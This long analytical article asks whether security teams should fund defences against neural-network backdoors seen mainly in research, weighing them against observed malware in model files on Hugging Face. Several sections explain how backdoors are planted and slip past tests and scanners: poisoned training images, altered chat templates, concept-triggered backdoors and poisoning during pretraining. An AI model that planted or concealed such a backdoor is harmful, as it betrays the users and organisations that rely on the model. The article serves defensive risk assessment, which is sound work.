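# Should security teams defend against AI backdoor techniques seen only in research?

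## What a neural-network backdoor is and what counts as research-only

A backdoor in an AI system is planted behaviour that stays hidden until a chosen condition, the trigger, occurs. Researchers have published ways of building backdoors into neural networks since 2017. Few of those methods have turned up in real attacks, and security teams disagree about how to handle the rest.

Suppose a company's security team has money for one more control this year. The company's engineers download AI models from Hugging Face, a large public site for sharing them. In May 2026, the security firm HiddenLayer's report *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* described an entry on that site that imitated an OpenAI release, copied its description almost word for word and contained a file that downloaded data-stealing software onto Windows machines. HiddenLayer later reported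 that the entry had reached the site's trending list, with more than 200,000 downloads in a day, before Hugging Face removed it, though the firm thought the attackers had probably inflated the download count. The team could buy a scanner that looks for this sort of malicious code in every model file, or it could pay for tests that look for backdoors in how a model behaves, a kind of attack its members have only read about in papers.

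### Weights, training and a trigger

A neural network is a long calculation whose result depends on numbers called weights, which it learns during training. A program feeds the network labelled examples, measures how far its answers are from the labels, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to shrink the gap. A network trained on photographs of road signs ends up with weights that turn a picture of a stop sign into the label "stop", but those weights contain no line that a reviewer could read as the rule for stop signs.

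In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) used this ordinary process to plant a backdoor. They took 8,612 images of US traffic signs, added copies of stop signs with a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, labelled those copies as speed-limit signs, and trained a network on the mixture. The network's average accuracy on unmarked signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for one trained without the altered images, but it classified over 90% of the stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

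Gu and colleagues formally define the attacker's goal as a network that meets the buyer's accuracy standard on the buyer's own test images but gives different answers from an honestly trained network whenever the trigger is present. The buyer does not know the trigger, so the test images will not contain it, and a good score does not show whether the network has a backdoor.

Retraining did not reliably remove the backdoor either. When Gu and colleagues retrained a backdoored US traffic-sign network to recognise Swedish signs, it scored 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images with the square. A network without the backdoor, retrained the same way, scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The gap widened when, before retraining, they multiplied by 20 the weights feeding the neurons that responded to the square. Accuracy then fell to 45.1% on images with the square and 68.3% on clean ones. A weight-level backdoor,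 meaning one stored in the weights, can therefore come from training, direct editing, or both.

These were small image classifiers, and the attacker controlled the whole training run. A good deal of the later research has stayed close to that setting. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two standard collections of tiny pictures, while only about a fifth had been tested on the harder ImageNet-1K. They also ran more than 3,000 experiments, in which the effectiveness of a defence varied substantially with the set-up. The security team's second option therefore has a weakness too, because the evidence that a given backdoor detector works is thinner than the number of papers would suggest.

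### Where a backdoor can enter

The road-sign backdoor came in through the training data. Planting examples in that data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants is called data poisoning, and not all data poisoning creates a backdoor. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) separates poisoning that makes a model worse in general, poisoning that makes it fail on particular inputs, and poisoning that installs a trigger. One of the paper's real cases is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which picked up offensive statements from the people talking to it. Tay was poisoned but had no backdoor, because no trigger was involved.

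Anyone can also download an open-weight model, train or edit a backdoor into it, and republish it. The new version may be advertised as an improvement, such as an "abliterated" model, which has been edited so that it no longer refuses requests. People who download it usually have no record of what else changed.

An adapter, usually of a type called LoRA, is a small set of weights added to a larger model to change its behaviour. A team that vets the large model but then loads an unvetted adapter has vetted only part of what it runs.

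Finally, a backdoor can be placed in the files distributed with the weights. A language model ships with a chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads. The common GGUF format packs the template and weights into a single file for local use. An attacker who alters the template can produce trigger-activated behaviour without changing any weights. Because this is not a weight-level backdoor, inspecting the weights will not find it.

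### Backdoors and file-borne malware

File-borne malware is ordinary malicious code carried in a model's files. It runs when someone loads the model or starts an accompanying program, regardless of how the model behaves. The fake OpenAI release was an example.

A model upload can be malicious without containing a neural-network backdoor. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a case from 24 November 2026 in which the security firm JFrog found a new Hugging Face account offering what looked like a small version of the Llama language model. The model's files contained a credential-stealing program in place of the weights. Five hours later the same account returned under a new name with another malicious upload, a model with no weights at all and therefore no behaviour in which to hide a backdoor.

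Adapters can carry such code too. Ali (2026), in *Malicious ML Model Report*, examined adapter files on Hugging Face that ran commands, read sensitive files and connected to outside servers when loaded. An adapter can therefore contain either a behavioural backdoor or ordinary malware, and a check for one will usually miss the other. Malware scanners look for code, but Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* explains that a model with a weight-level backdoor may differ from the benign one only by a subtle change in some numbers.

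In general computer security, a "backdoor" is a covert way into a machine, whereas a neural-network backdoor is a trigger hidden in a model's weights. The Next Web's *The AI industry's model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026) used the word in the general sense when it reported hundreds of malicious entries that "steal credentials, open backdoors" and hijack AI agents. The article is good evidence of malware carried in files, but very little evidence that attackers are filling model-sharing sites with backdoored neural networks.

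Much of the disagreement over budgets depends on whether people have seen malware embedded in model files or backdoors in the weights themselves. MITRE, an American nonprofit, maintains ATLAS, a public catalog of attacks on AI systems, and rates each technique by the evidence that anyone has used it. In the July 2026 edition (*ATLAS*, 2026), malware embedded in model files has the top rating, "Realized". Poisoned models, a category that covers any malicious change to the weights, are rated one level lower, "Demonstrated". People can therefore cite the catalog to argue either that model-sharing sites are under attack or that weight-level backdoors remain a research topic.

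### A ladder of evidence

MITRE introduced its ratings in September 2025. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines a "Feasible" technique as one that has worked in a research or academic setting, a "Demonstrated" technique as one that has worked in a red-team exercise (an authorised mock attack) or on a realistic AI system, and a "Realized" technique as one that a real attacker has used in a real incident. When deciding what to fund, it helps to split "Realized" into attacks that harmed someone and attacks that were released but harmed no one.

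| Evidence | What it takes | Nearest MITRE level | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory demonstration | Researchers make the technique work on a model of their own | Feasible | The road signs of Gu and colleagues |
| Demonstration on a real product | Researchers or authorised testers make it work on a system like those in use | Demonstrated | Altered chat templates, as MITRE rated them in July 2026 |
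| Malicious release | Someone with malicious intent publishes or uses it | Realized, if the release counts as an incident | The credential stealer that JFrog found |
| Confirmed victim | An identifiable person or organisation suffers the effect | Realized | Microsoft, through the poisoning of Tay |

A research-only technique is an attack that researchers have demonstrated, perhaps even on a real product, but that has no confirmed malicious use. A technique is "in the wild" once someone with malicious intent has used or released it outside research and authorised tests, even if no victim is known. Release is enough because it shows that an attacker found the method worth the trouble, which is most of what a security team needs to know when deciding whether to budget for a defence. Victims show how much damage followed, but they may never notice the attack or may keep quiet about it.

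Release does not always lead to harm. In the JFrog case, the malicious program ran 14 seconds after upload, on the machine that had made it, and sent the attacker's own keys to Hugging Face. ThreatRoundup reports that Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day and that JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

Download counts do not settle the matter either. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports 2,428 downloads but correctly notes that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. A download also does not show that the attack ran, so 2,428 is an upper limit on the number of victims.

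Intent can be just as hard to establish. The repository that Ali reported had a name ending in "test-lora-weights". Its connections to outside servers look like an attack, but a careless experiment might look much the same.

A broad catalog entry can also make a technique look better documented than it is. MITRE rates training-data poisoning as Realized, but the entry covers biased answers and degraded performance as well as backdoors that specific inputs activate. Tay alone would justify the rating for poisoning in general, so the rating doesn't show whether anyone outside research has poisoned training data to plant a triggered backdoor.

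A technique's place on the ladder can change overnight. For most of November 2026, a defender could reasonably have classed altered chat templates as research-only. The security firm Pillar Security had shown the idea in July 2025, an academic team had since measured it on 18 models, and MITRE had added an entry for it on 31 July 2026, rated Demonstrated. On 27 November, Düzgün published the results of a scan of all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face. Five of them, from two uploaders, used altered templates to give the model hidden instructions. Düzgün notes that the earlier studies had used test models in the lab. The report did not make the method more dangerous, and at least one of the malicious files had already been online for days. "Research-only" describes what people have found and confirmed, which can lag behind what attackers are doing.

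Malware hidden in model files has also moved from research to real attacks. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* describes an upload of 27 March 2026 that posed as Qwen2, a well-known Chinese language model, and ran an attacker's code when loaded. It used an old packaging format to get past every scanner on the site, exploiting a weakness that academic researchers had already described. The malware was discovered three days after it was uploaded.

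### Who has to decide

Operational defenders are the people who must protect working systems with a fixed budget, and their exposure differs. A company that downloads models receives finished files and knows little about how they were made, so its main concern is republished weights, adapters and bundled files. A model host such as Hugging Face has to screen millions of uploads from strangers, and files it removes may remain available elsewhere. Two days after Düzgün's report, KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found all five repositories disabled on Hugging Face but an identical copy of one malicious file still available from Ollama, another distributor. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, produce their own weights, so attackers are more likely to reach them through training data, which comes from sources the developers do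 not control.

Few of these defenders read the research papers themselves, and many rely on public catalogs that sort the attacks. The American standards agency NIST (2025) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, meant to give the field a common language, for those who "design, develop, deploy, evaluate and govern AI systems". *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), by the consultancy Thoughtworks, recommends the ATLAS catalog to teams working out which threats apply to them. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, thank JPMorganChase, Lloyds Banking Group, Microsoft, Siemens and a dozen other firms for contributing to ATLAS.

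None of this proves that a bank moves money when a rating changes. But Cunningham and Dotter also announce a filter that lets users sort ATLAS by maturity, so that they can "better prioritize emerging versus mature threats". A team short of time could reasonably look only at the Realized techniques. In the July 2026 edition, that team would have seen the entry for embedded malware but missed the specific entry for altered chat templates, four months before Düzgün found attackers using such templates.

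## The case for defending first against observed attacks

There is a serious argument for looking only at the techniques ATLAS marks as Realized, even though a team that does so will miss some things. Attackers already use more methods than most companies can defend against, and a defence against a method nobody uses stops no attacks. On this view, teams should deal with stolen passwords, unpatched servers and malware in model files before weight-level backdoors. Those backdoors should get higher priority once someone catches an attacker using one.

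### How teams choose which software flaws to fix

Ordinary software security already works roughly like this. Each publicly reported software flaw gets an identifier called a CVE, and *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in November that the year's total had passed 100,000. No team can fix flaws at that rate, so CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, keeps a much shorter list called the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog. According to UZCERT, Uzbekistan's computer emergency team, the list opened in November 2021 with 311 flaws and includes only those with proof that attackers have used them. US federal civilian agencies must fix the listed flaws by set dates, and many private companies use the list too.

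KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions to KEV from January to 27 November 2026. Compared with 100,000 new CVEs, that is about 0.3%. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard that pools several lists of exploited flaws, shows 674 listings and 57,883 published CVEs for the first eight months of the year, or about 1.2%.

Neither percentage is the share of flaws that attackers ever exploit. Zero Day Clock warns against dividing one count by the other, partly because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers. The two counts also cover different flaws. For example, a CISA notice of 2 June 2026, carried in Cal Poly's *Feed aggregator* (2026), added a Linux flaw whose identifier dates from 2022. Attackers may likewise start exploiting some of this year's flaws in 2030. Still, the corrections would have to be enormous to show that attackers exploit most published flaws.

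The gap between published and exploited flaws is growing because AI models now find old flaws faster than attackers exploit them. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) cites figures from Talos, Cisco's threat-intelligence unit, showing that published CVEs rose 105% in a year while additions to KEV, the catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities, rose 37%. Microsoft's October release contained 1,415 advisories, and attackers had already exploited one of those flaws when the release came out.

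Many companies fail to fix even the short list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Sultan (2026), in *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated*, reports Verizon's finding that organisations had completely fixed only about a quarter of the KEV flaws detected on their systems. It is hard to justify asking their security teams to start testing for backdoors that no criminal is known to have used.

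But many software teams also act before an attack is observed, using EPSS, a score from the incident-response association FIRST. 0dayNews' *KEV Tracker* describes it as a modelled probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days. A flaw can score high on EPSS before it appears on KEV. A sensible team might fix the KEV flaws first, then work down the rest by EPSS score. The equivalent for AI would be to rank backdoor techniques by how likely attackers are to use them, whether or not those techniques have been seen in attacks. However, EPSS can draw on a long record of past exploitation, and weight-level backdoors have no such record.

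The comparison is also weak because a CVE is one flaw in one product, whereas a backdoor technique is a method that may work on thousands of models. Attackers exploit memory errors constantly, even though they never touch most of the individual memory errors in published software. The 1% figure for individual flaws is therefore little help in predicting whether attackers will adopt a whole technique, but it does show that publication by itself is weak evidence of a coming attack.

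### Attackers prefer cheap methods

Much of the research on attacking AI concerns evasion, which means changing an input so that a trained model produces the wrong output. The more powerful methods compute gradients, which show how a small change to each part of the input would affect the output. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, for attackers computing gradients outside research and found none.

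They then obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to spot phishing websites. In July 2022, the company's detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages, so human experts had to check them. The researchers reviewed these pages by hand and found that the vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small subset of the others, which they examined closely, they found low-effort tactics that phishers have used for decades and that still worked.

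Apruzzese and colleagues explain this with economics, arguing that an attacker will take the route to the goal that requires the fewest resources. They cite a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few attempts (queries) as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last of the leading teams to finish. The third-place team used 608 but was the first to finish. Both teams relied on what they already knew about phishing. A criminal in a hurry might well prefer the third-place team's method.

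Researchers rarely measure such costs. The four leading security conferences published 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning between 2019 and 2021, and only three gave a cost in dollars. Most of the attack papers used query counts, which leave out the attacker's time.

The same reasoning applies to backdoors. A criminal who wants a company's passwords can put a password stealer in a model file, as the makers of the fake OpenAI release did. Training a backdoor into the weights takes more work and lets the criminal influence only the model's output. Unless that output controls something valuable, the criminal gains more from the password stealer with less work.

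However, Apruzzese and colleagues were looking for evasion, and their phishing data would have been a poor place to find a backdoor. The experts saw only the pages that left the detector unsure, so a page that made the detector confidently wrong would never have reached them. A good backdoor causes that kind of confident error, as it did with the stop signs of Gu and colleagues. Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

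Later papers have added little. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which covers network intrusion detection systems, says there is still no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade one. But it takes that statement from earlier work by Apruzzese and others, so the statement doesn't reflect a new search.

People in industry have often agreed that these attacks can wait. In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), a set of interviews with companies, one security analyst said, "Our top threat vector is spearphishing and malware on the box", and called attacks on machine learning "futuristic". Their views on backdoors are less clear. When asked to pick one threat, four people chose backdoored models and two chose evasion. Researchers and practitioners do have different concerns, but researchers are not always the more worried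 group. Appel (2025), in *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, reviewed later studies and found that researchers concentrate on evasion while practitioners worry most about poisoning and stolen models.

### Whether attackers have the access they need

An attacker also needs access to the target system. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) report an anonymous survey, run from April to July 2023, that asked 271 people who work on AI in industry who could reach their training data, models and outputs. About half the respondents had models in production, and 201 of the 271 answered every question. The researchers compared the answers with the assumptions behind published attacks.

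In the standard research setup, a backdoor attacker needs access to the training data and, later, to the model's inputs. Outsiders could access the training data of 6.6% of the respondents, and both the training data and the model's inputs of only 4.7%, or about 13 people.

Published attacks also tend to assume that the attacker can change a large share of the training data. In 20 of the 32 backdoor papers that Grosse and colleagues drew from an earlier review, the attack altered between 10% and 30% of the training set. Fewer than 11% of survey respondents took that share of their data from public sources. Most of the others who answered took less or none, though a sizeable group took more.

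This is good evidence that the usual laboratory set-up is rare in industry. It is weaker evidence about companies that download finished models, because someone who publishes a backdoored model does not need access to a company's training data. Of the respondents, 48.1% took models from third parties and trained them further on their own data, about ten times the number who fitted the usual laboratory set-up. Only 24.3% said they used no third-party models. Grosse and colleagues make the same point and conclude that all six attacks they studied, including backdoors, are possible in practice.

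The 48.1% measures how many people are exposed, not how many have been attacked. The survey also relied on what respondents knew about their own systems, reached mostly Europeans and North Americans, and is more than three years old.

### Why the number of papers is a poor guide

There are many papers about these techniques even though few attackers use them, perhaps partly because attacks are easier to publish than defences. In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) sorted the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and counted 644 on attacks and 518 on defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. Among papers from security venues, the ratio was 2.10 to 1.

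Zhang attributes this to the different standards that attack and defence papers face. An attack paper can succeed by breaking one version of one model under favourable conditions, while a defence paper has to show that its method works across many models and against attackers who adapt to it, without making the model much slower or less accurate. A researcher who needs publications therefore has a reason to choose attacks and to test them where they work best. The backdoor papers that assume control of 10% to 30% of the training data look like examples of this.

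The exact ratio deserves little weight because it depends on which reviews are included. One of the 16 reviews, on attacks by people without inside knowledge of a model, cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers. Another, on defences with mathematical guarantees, cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. None of the 16 is specifically about backdoors, and Abad and colleagues found no shortage of defence papers on that subject.

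Zhang also accepts that a field may need to map its threats before it can build good defences. An attack can work even if researchers had an incentive to publish it. That incentive is a reason to judge a technique by what an attacker would need to use it, rather than by the number of papers about it.

### Putting a price on robustness

The most explicit argument for waiting comes from Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*. They ask when a company should pay for a "robust" model, one that an attacker cannot easily make misbehave. Training such a model can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing, and the result is usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. The company bears these drawbacks even when nobody is attacking.

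Let *A* be the normal model's accuracy, *p* the share of inputs that are attacks, and *z* the accuracy lost by making the model robust. An ordinary error costs cₙ and an error caused by an attack costs cₐ. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack on the normal model succeeds. Its average cost per input is then

cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A) + cₐp.

The robust model makes slightly more errors, but it makes them no more often on attacks than on anything else. Its average cost is

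cₙ(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + cₐp(1 − A + z).

Setting the two equal and cancelling the common terms gives the break-even point:

cₐp(A − z) = cₙ(1 − p)z.

The left side is the loss from attacks that robustness prevents, and the right side is the cost of the additional errors on ordinary inputs. If both kinds of error cost the same, this reduces to z = Ap. Suppose a model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks. A robust model is then worth having only if it gives up at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, which means it must be at least 94.05% accurate.

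Attacks usually cost more than ordinary errors, though. A bank may recover a loan that it approved by mistake, but a fraudster will already have moved the money abroad. The general form is

cₐ/cₙ = (1 − p)z / (p(A − z)).

Suppose that making the same 95% accurate model robust lowers its accuracy by one percentage point, and that one input in a million is an attack. Robustness then saves money only if a successful attack costs more than about 10,600 times as much as an ordinary error, or about $106,000 if ordinary errors cost $10 each. (These figures come from Raff and colleagues' starting equation, because their simplified equation is missing a factor of *z* in one term.)

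The expense of extra training makes robust models even harder to justify. If all errors cost the same and D is the training premium spread over each prediction, an error must cost at least D/(Ap − z) for a robust model to be worthwhile. If 1% of inputs are attacks and robustness lowers accuracy by half a percentage point, that minimum is about 222 times the premium per prediction. If *z* is larger than Ap, a robust model isn't worthwhile at any premium. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies should not build robust models now.

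### How Raff and colleagues rate poisoning

They then apply the model to different attacks and to attackers who know different amounts. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see answers, a grey-box attacker knows some of the details, and a white-box attacker knows everything about the target model and has its training data. They count planting backdoors as a form of poisoning.

| Attack | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
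|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Unrealistic | Unrealistic | Impractical |
| Stealing a model or its data | Solvable | Solvable | Impractical |
| Evasion | Realistic | Realistic | Impractical |

An "unrealistic" attack is unlikely to happen unless the company is negligent, and an "impractical" one requires the attacker to have so much information that it isn't worth carrying out. Raff and colleagues argue that someone who has to alter a large amount of data could usually achieve more in other ways, and that companies can check who labels their data. They also cite evidence that poisoning often fails, but it comes from a study of poisoning against facial recognition, which is quite different from hiding a trigger in a language model.

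They also looked for real cases. They started with the case studies in ATLAS, removed those without a detailed outside account and those done entirely by hand, and added some well-known papers that claimed to be realistic. They found no black-box or grey-box poisoning in the resulting eight cases. They list two as white-box poisoning, but one involved a hat with a printed patch that confuses face recognition, and in the other a company left its face-recognition code and training data exposed online. Nobody altered training data in either account. The most costly attack they describe was a fraud in which criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to pass a Chinese tax office's face check and took $77 million.

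The review excluded manual attacks, so it left out Tay, the best-known case of poisoning. This matters little for backdoors, since Tay had no trigger. The review's small size is a more serious limit, because eight cases, several of them research demonstrations, are too few to estimate how often a rare attack occurs.

Yet the ratings depend on such a number. For poisoning, Raff and colleagues multiply a *p* of roughly zero by a "large" attack cost and get roughly zero. They say the entries rest partly on "our judgment", and this result depends almost entirely on it. But with *p* at one in a million and a loss of $10 million, the expected loss is $10 per input, or $10 million a year for a system that handles a million inputs a year. In the earlier example, raising *p* from one in a million to one in ten thousand cuts the break-even ratio from about 10,600 to about 106.

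They also limit the ratings in the table to an average company, and they advise governments, banks and successful model suppliers to take these attacks more seriously. They call it a realistic threat that a hacker could break into a supplier and poison the models its customers use. They expect attacks on models to eventually become the easiest route as companies improve their other defences. A model host or frontier developer could therefore agree with every number in the paper and still have reason to prepare.

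### Checking a download costs no accuracy

Raff and colleagues built their model for evasion attacks, and it fits backdoors badly. An evasion attacker has to craft each malicious input, so it makes sense to measure attacks as a share of all inputs. But someone who plants a backdoor does the work once and may use the trigger only once, at a moment when it does great damage, so a very successful backdoor could look negligible by that measure.

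Scanning a model before using it also avoids any loss of accuracy, so *z* is zero and the main obstacle in the calculation disappears. The company still has to pay for the scan, including the time that staff spend on false alarms. For a downloaded model, the relevant probability is the chance *q* that it contains a backdoor. If a scan finds a fraction *d* of backdoors and an undetected one would cost *L*, the scan is worth up to q × d × L. Suppose that one model in 10,000 has a backdoor, the scan finds half of them, and each would cost $2 million. The company should then be willing to pay up to $100 per model.

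Those figures are invented, and the strongest argument for defending first against observed attacks is that real figures are easier to get for them. For file-borne malware, a team can begin to estimate *q* from known incidents and can test a scanner on real samples. For weight-level backdoors, it has to guess *q*, and it cannot be sure of *d* either, given the uneven results that Abad and colleagues found. A team with money for one control should therefore buy the malware scanner. If a backdoor check later becomes available for a few dollars a model, the same calculation could justify buying that too, even if nobody has yet caught an attacker using such a backdoor.

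## The case for defending before an attack is observed

People who want to prepare early argue that a security team can know enough about an attack to act before anyone catches a criminal using it. They do not usually claim that attackers are already using weight-level backdoors. When Microsoft published a new way of making these backdoors in November 2026, it said it had seen no attacker use the method but recommended defences anyway.

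### Who holds this view, and what they sell

The clearest statements come from Microsoft. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) write in *Lazare, veni foras* that "model weights should be treated like code", meaning that companies should audit them before use and watch for later changes. Two of the five researchers work on Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find weaknesses, and the other three at Microsoft Research. Kobie (2026), in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, quotes their reason for raising the matter now. AI agents, programs in which a model runs commands and uses other software, often work unattended with wide access, so "the integrity of model weights is a security concern". Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) makes the more general case that testing for known bad behaviour is fairly easy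 and the harder job is "building assurance against unknown or evolving manipulation". Microsoft sells security software and offers malware scanning for prominent models on Foundry, its AI platform.

Pillar Security has a more direct commercial interest. When Fogel (2025) announced Pillar's altered-template attack in *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, he urged companies to treat model files as "active code" and advertised Pillar's platform as a way to find bad ones. Pillar also gives away a template scanner, and in November 2026 it announced that it would be bought by Vanta, a compliance-software company. Düzgün did later find malicious templates on Hugging Face. Pillar's commercial interest does not make its warning wrong, but it is a reason to be careful with the company's account of how large the danger is.

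Supporters of early defense often cite Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on security, though he has said little on the question. *Backdooring Open-Weight AI Models* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an experiment by the security firm ProjectDiscovery and introduces it with "This is a problem". Schneier adds that AI systems are "vulnerable to all the supply-chain attacks" that affect ordinary software, meaning attacks that arrive through something the victim buys or downloads. He does not recommend a product or tell anyone to take money away from defenses against observed attacks.

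Governments are more cautious than the vendors. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations* is joint guidance from New Zealand's cyber security centre and its counterparts abroad, including Britain's NCSC and the US National Security Agency. It warns that any component, from training data to hardware, may contain weaknesses an attacker could exploit, but it leaves each organisation to decide which measures come first. Earlier guidelines from CISA and the British NCSC, as SC Media summarised them, treated data poisoning as a threat that needs its own security measures. NIST's taxonomy does not set spending priorities. None of these bodies has clearly said that a company should pay for backdoor defences before it deals with attacks already under way.

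However, IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, funded and ran a programme called TrojAI to produce software that detects backdoors in AI systems "before they are deployed".

### Attackers move to whatever is least defended

Advocates of early defence share Apruzzese and colleagues' premise that attackers take the easiest route to their goal. If companies get better at catching malware in model files, that route becomes harder, and attackers will look for another. Backdoors are an obvious choice because few people check for them. Trend Micro, which sells security products, writes that in open-source AI "security remains a step behind".

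A gap of this kind can stay open when no company takes responsibility for closing it. Fogel found that Hugging Face's scanners looked for malicious code and passed a file with an altered chat template. Hugging Face told Pillar in June 2025 that this was not a vulnerability and that it planned no immediate change. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models locally, told Pillar the same month that users were responsible for choosing models they could trust.

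Spending now would be justified only if easier attacks were starting to fail, though, and there is little sign of that. Companies have yet to finish fixing most of the flaws that attackers are known to exploit, and ordinary malware such as the fake OpenAI release still gets through. Attackers who do turn to AI backdoors will probably stop at the first technique that works. The uploaders whom Düzgün found had edited a template, which requires no training. That supports checking templates now, but it is much weaker evidence for defending against weight-level backdoors, which take more effort to create.

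### A good backdoor is built not to be seen

A backdoored model passes ordinary tests, as the road-sign network did. If it then does its damage in a way that looks like an accident, the victim will not report an attack. ProjectDiscovery, in the passage Schneier quotes, warns companies that if one of their models had such a backdoor, "almost nothing you run today would notice". A lack of reported attacks is therefore weak evidence that none have happened, and defenders should not wait for a report before acting.

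Some backdoors are triggered by a concept rather than a fixed phrase. In AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a researcher planted the same backdoor of this kind in five open-weight models, with one small round of extra training for each. The models had to recognise the concept from many small cues, so a defender who searches their inputs for a suspicious string will find none.

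A lack of reports can't rule out a hidden backdoor, but the same reasoning could justify fear of anything, including a hidden flaw in every office keyboard. The case for defending early also requires someone who would gain from the backdoor, something valuable that it could reach, and a method cheap enough to be worth using. A coding agent that holds a company's passwords easily meets the first two conditions, but it is harder to say who would pay to corrupt a chatbot that answers history questions.

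Most backdoors that are useful to an attacker become visible when they are triggered. An agent that sends passwords to an outside server may leave a record in the network logs, and the thief then has to use the passwords. Investigators might blame the theft on something else, but they would have evidence to examine. Sabotage is harder to recognize because a wrong answer or subtly insecure code looks like an ordinary mistake. The argument that attacks could be happening unseen is therefore much stronger for sabotage than for theft.

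An attack may seem invisible only because nobody has looked for it. In 2025 Fogel described altered templates as "completely invisible to users and security systems". Seven months later, Fogel (2026), in *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation*, wrote that anyone who reads a template can spot the added logic. The second description is more useful to a security team because it suggests a simple check, which is to read the template. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* similarly calls Pillar's original finding scary because practitioners could see so little, not because of any widespread exploit.

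A commenter on Schneier's post asked whether a backdoored model was any worse than an ordinary program downloaded without checking. An official release may be no worse, since a company can compare the file's digital fingerprint with the developer's. That check fails for an abliterated model, because its file is supposed to differ from the original. Another commenter replied that nobody could test a language model on every possible input, and that its weights could not be read step by step like a program.

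### Defences take longer to build than attacks

An attacker needs only one method that works on one model, while a defender needs a detector that works on many models and against unknown triggers, without too many false alarms. If building such a detector takes years and attackers can adopt a published method in weeks, a defender who waits for the first observed attack will be unprotected for years.

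TrojAI's results support the first half of this. Resilience Media (2026) reports that detection techniques rarely transferred well from one type of AI system to another, and that methods for image-recognition models often performed poorly on language models. The programme also had to deal with "natural" Trojans, which are trigger-like weaknesses that nobody planted. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, 2026) lists them among the programme's main evaluation results. For example, a network trained mostly on photographs of cows in fields may learn to respond to the grass. Detecting a natural Trojan reveals a real weakness but doesn't show that anyone attacked the model.

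Microsoft's scanner, released in February 2026, is more developed but still limited. It looks for traces that backdoors tend to leave, such as the model repeating the examples used to plant the backdoor. Microsoft tested it on language models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights) and reported few false positives. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output and less well when the output varies, as it would if a model wrote different insecure code each time. It also needs the model's files, so a company cannot use it on a model it rents over the internet.

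But the same evidence also supports the sceptic's case. If detectors do not transfer, a company that bought one for image models in advance would have had little protection when it switched to language models. Early spending is worthwhile only if the defence works against the attack that eventually arrives and takes longer to build than the defender's warning time would allow. Records of where a model came from, or limits on what an agent may do, are more likely to meet both conditions than a detector tuned to one kind of trigger.

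The delay sometimes comes from slow adoption rather than slow engineering. Fogel writes that signing and checking templates is not technically difficult and that "the challenge is adoption". A company can adopt these measures quickly once it decides to. Long research programmes make sense for IARPA, Microsoft and perhaps a large model host, but an ordinary company with money for one more security control cannot build a detector and has to wait for someone else's.

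### A compromised model can spread before anyone knows

People rarely run an open-weight model as its developer released it. They compress it to fit a smaller computer, train it on their own data, merge it with other models and publish the result. Fogel counted more than 180,000 compressed models on Hugging Face in January 2026, many of them from third parties. If a backdoor survives these changes and nobody records which model came from which, deleting the original file will leave the backdoor in the models derived from it.

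There is evidence that backdoors can survive later changes to the model. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, cites studies in which backdoored models kept the planted behaviour after other people adapted them to new tasks. Yiming Zhang (2026) found in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that a backdoor planted in a model's initial training data survived later training on clean data.

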